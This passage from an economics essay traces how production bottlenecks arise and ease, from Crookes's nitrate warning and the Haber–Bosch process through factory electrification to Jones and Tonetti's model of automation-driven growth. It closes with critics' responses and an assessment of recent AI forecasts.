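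His remedy was to make nitrate from air with electric sparks. He knew that this might be "simply shifting difficulties a little further back", so he checked whether electricity would run short next, and concluded that Niagara alone could supply enough. But by his own figures of 14,000 kilowatt-hours a ton and 12 million tons a year, the process would have needed about 19 gigawatts of continuous power. That is more than three times what the whole Niagara River could generate, so electricity would have become the new bottleneck.

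A different substitute, synthetic ammonia, avoided the problem. In October 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent on making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure, with iron to speed up the reaction. Carl Bosch developed it into an industrial process, and the first plant opened in 1913. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) notes that the process needed much less energy than earlier methods. Haber said his main motive was the growing demand for food, but he also wanted to supply Germany with explosives. When a blockade cut off Chilean nitrate in the First World War, the process kept German munitions factories running.

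Changing farming took much longer. In the preface to a new edition of *The Wheat Problem*, Crookes (1917) complained that wheat yields had hardly risen in twenty years. Until then, farmers must have fed the growing population mainly by planting more land. Crookes had expected a shortage by the early 1930s, but the world had a glut of wheat by then, and the Haber–Bosch process probably contributed little to it. The process had its great effect later. Erisman estimates that it made possible the food eaten by 44 per cent of the world's people by 2000 and 48 per cent by 2008.

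The Haber–Bosch process also created a pollution problem. In 2005 farms used about 100 million tonnes of nitrogen made this way, while people consumed only 17 million tonnes in food. Much of the rest escaped into the air and water, and this pollution feeds algal blooms and reduces the variety of wild plants. It has not limited food production as a nitrogen shortage would, but it gives governments a reason to restrict fertiliser use.

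Crookes had also considered doing without wheat. He suggested that people would come to rely more on tropical crops, and had heard that unripe bananas made excellent bread.

### Factories built around a steam engine

Electric motors show how slow a redesign can be. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 electricity showed little sign of making business more efficient. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which History News Network summarises.

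In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts that ran at the same speed. Builders stacked the machines on several floors to keep them near the engine. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept the same shafts, belts and multi-storey building, and gained little. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use a cheaper single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

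Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates this change to between 1880 and 1930. Devine found that the new arrangement saved energy, but getting more output from the same labour and equipment mattered more. Productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly only after the First World War, about 40 years after the first generating stations opened.

The motors were available long before that. But a company with a sound multi-storey factory would have had to scrap it to get their full benefit, and few did so while the old plant was still profitable. Once power was cheap, the scarce inputs were suitable buildings and people who knew how to lay them out.

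### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti make the best economic case that bottlenecks persist, in the March 2026 version of their paper. They study productivity growth, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment cannot explain. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and

productivity growth = general improvement + improvement in people + machines' share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

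Growth in American private business averaged 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. The first two terms together contributed at most −0.1 points. Machines' share of income averaged 35 per cent, and their productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 points a year faster than people's. Multiplying these two figures gives about 1.3 points, so faster improvement in machines accounts for all of the growth and offsets the small loss from the first two terms.

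If firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks, machines would still have improved as fast as they did, but only at the tasks they already did. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, so as the automated tasks became cheaper, their share of spending would have shrunk. By 2023 the machines' share of income would have been almost zero instead of 42 per cent, and improving them further would have added almost nothing. The freeze would have removed 87 per cent of productivity growth, so productivity would have risen by about 12 per cent over the 73 years instead of 140 per cent.

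This result shows that weak links limit growth, because 73 years of improvement in a fixed set of machines would have achieved very little. But weak links need not last, since growth came from automating one after another. In the model, replacing a worker with a machine brings no immediate gain, because a firm does so when the two cost exactly the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

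The paper also gives a rough idea of how long such bottlenecks last. Firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and at that rate half of them would be automated in 41 years. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2 per cent, which would shorten the time to about 17 years. These rates are averages, and the tasks that remain longest may be the hardest to automate.

The 87 per cent figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks machines did in each decade by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the data no longer show machines improving much faster than people, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth. The loss also depends on σ. It is 57 per cent at a σ of 0.1 and 134 per cent at 0.5, and a loss above 100 per cent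 means that productivity would have fallen. At a talk in February, Jones and Tonetti had still put automation's contribution at around half.

The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved the machines just as quickly even if there had been no new tasks to use them on. Jones and Tonetti accept that research would probably have changed direction in that case.

### Two simulations of the future

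The second half of the paper adds a feedback loop in which better machines raise output, part of that output funds research, and the research improves the machines further. Jones and Tonetti run this model forward twice, once with machines improving as they have in private business and once as if the whole economy behaved like the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
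|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0 per cent | 4.2 per cent |
| Economic growth later | 2.5 per cent in 2075 | Nearly 10 per cent in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13 per cent above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060 |

The model no longer describes a real economy once income becomes infinite, but growth would be explosive well before then unless some essential tasks always needed people. If 5 per cent of tasks did, unlimited output of the other 95 per cent would raise total output only about 3.6-fold. After that, the economy would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks, which is half a per cent a year in the simulations.

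For each simulation, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about how many tasks machines eventually do: all of them, all but a share that keeps shrinking towards zero, or all but 3 per cent. In the private-business version, the first assumption leads to explosive growth in the distant future, the second to steadily faster growth and the third to near-stagnation. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so the data since 1950 cannot show which one the economy is on.

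### The critics and the economists' answers

Coey, commenting on an earlier draft, objects that AI may change numbers that the model takes from historical data. One of these numbers describes how hard new ideas are to find as old ones accumulate. AI may make new ideas easier to find by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

In the model from the March version, growth eventually explodes if a measure of feedback strength is above 1. This measure is 0.95 in the private-business version and 2.06 in the computer version. Jones and Tonetti set the parameter for finding ideas at −2. If AI raised it to −1, the private-business measure would rise to about 1.4.

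The economists' partial answer is that crossing the threshold is a poor guide to timing. Even at 2.06, the explosion takes about 40 years because machines must first take over nearly all the weak links. Changing this number alone would therefore not produce the very fast growth that many AI researchers expect.

Coey also points out that in the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas companies have good reason to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. Rosenberg described inventors doing this in nineteenth-century machine shops. But companies had the same reason after 1950, and the automation rate that Jones and Tonetti measured already includes the results. Coey's objection works only if AI lets companies aim their research better, or respond to bottlenecks sooner, than before. He concedes that beating the model would require another model, and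 he does not offer one.

The blog Bayesian Investor treats the disagreement as a question of timing. Its author expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The value of σ would then hardly matter, because the scarce tasks would no longer depend on human labour.

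The author is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show much effect from recent AI. The evidence for the 2030 date is weaker. It comes largely from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete on a computer, and the author assumes that physical tasks will follow. Even if the software is ready, somebody has to build the robots, and their owners may have to rearrange workplaces designed for people, as factory owners did for electric motors. The author expects new limits after 2030, such as energy, but not ones that depend on people.

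Economists who expect slower growth can point to US income per person, which has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Conversable Economist notes in its summary of Jones's essay that this pace held through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the transistor. Jones argues that growth speeds up only when machines take over the vast majority of weak links, and none of those inventions came close to that. Despite the spread of computers, the automation rate across private business has also stayed near 2 per cent a year since 1950, and it slowed slightly after 2000. But it rose substantially in the software industry. If other industries follow, that will be early evidence for the critics.

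### Software, equipment, biology and law

Some limits have taken much longer to relieve than others, as these cases show:

| Kind of limit | Shorter case | Longer case |
|---|---|---|
| Software and methods | About 1 year to get past the 20-layer limit of neural networks | Almost 3 years in which OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell |
| Capital equipment | 5 years from Haber's patent to the first ammonia plant | 37 years from Cartwright's power loom to a commercial success |
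| Biology | 342 days from a virus's genome to an authorised vaccine | About 60 years of almost continuous rises in the cost of a new drug |
| Law and professional rules | 18 days for the emergency review of that vaccine | More than 10 years with the 2015 guidelines on genetic variants, whose replacement is still a draft |

Some bottlenecks' durations are counted from the first sign of trouble and others from the first remedy, and there are too few cases to give an average. The shortest time a bottleneck could last differs more clearly between cases. In software, a programmer who has found a better method can pass it on in a day, so nearly all the delay comes from finding it.

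Equipment takes time to build even when everyone knows the design, as the shortage of high-bandwidth memory shows. Biology also sets minimum times, such as the year of follow-up in some drug trials.

Legal bottlenecks vary the most in how long they last. Officials can change a rule overnight without building anything, and they sometimes do so in an emergency. Without an emergency, a rule can outlast the reason for it by decades, because the people affected have to agree on a new one.

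AI would shorten some of these delays much more than others. Ten years passed between Crookes's warning and Haber's patent, and another five before the first plant. Instant discovery would have cut those 15 years to about five, or somewhat less if AI had also solved Bosch's engineering problems. Instant discovery would have saved little time in factory electrification, because the motors already existed and the delay came from replacing buildings.

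### How good are forecasts of the next limit?

Crookes invited his critics to "stone me as a false prophet" if events proved him wrong. The chemist Henry Armstrong, who had heard the 1898 address, criticized him in *Future Food Supply* in 1930. Armstrong recalled that a traveller famous for his tall stories had appeared at the same meeting, and said he now thought Crookes "the greater romancer".

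That was harsh, since nitrogen was as important as Crookes thought. Wulf and McKee made a similar mistake about computer memory, identifying a real limit but expecting it to bind too soon. The forecast that AI would run out of human text may prove to be another case. All these forecasters measured the scarce input with some care but assumed people would keep using it in much the same way. A warning can also help prevent the shortage it predicts, because inventors can learn from it where to look, though nobody has shown that Crookes's speech influenced Haber.

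Recent forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

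AI's abilities have grown faster than expected, but most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. This would fit with other inputs limiting the economy, but also with companies needing more time to put the new models to use.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems at first to contradict Todd, but its results fit his contrast between AI's abilities and its economic effects. By August 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions about AI, and four had been too optimistic. The one that came true was about performance on a test, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 per cent of code and join the workforce as agents. However, five predictions chosen for their prominence are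 weak evidence.

Todd did not score forecasts of which input would run short, or for how long. His results are evidence against forecasts that a limit would stop AI's progress before late 2026. They are weaker evidence about Jones and Tonetti's two simulations. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, so the whole economy is evidently not yet behaving like the computer industry, though it could later. Bayesian Investor's prediction about robots will be a better test, because it specifies both the limit and the year by which that limit should be gone.
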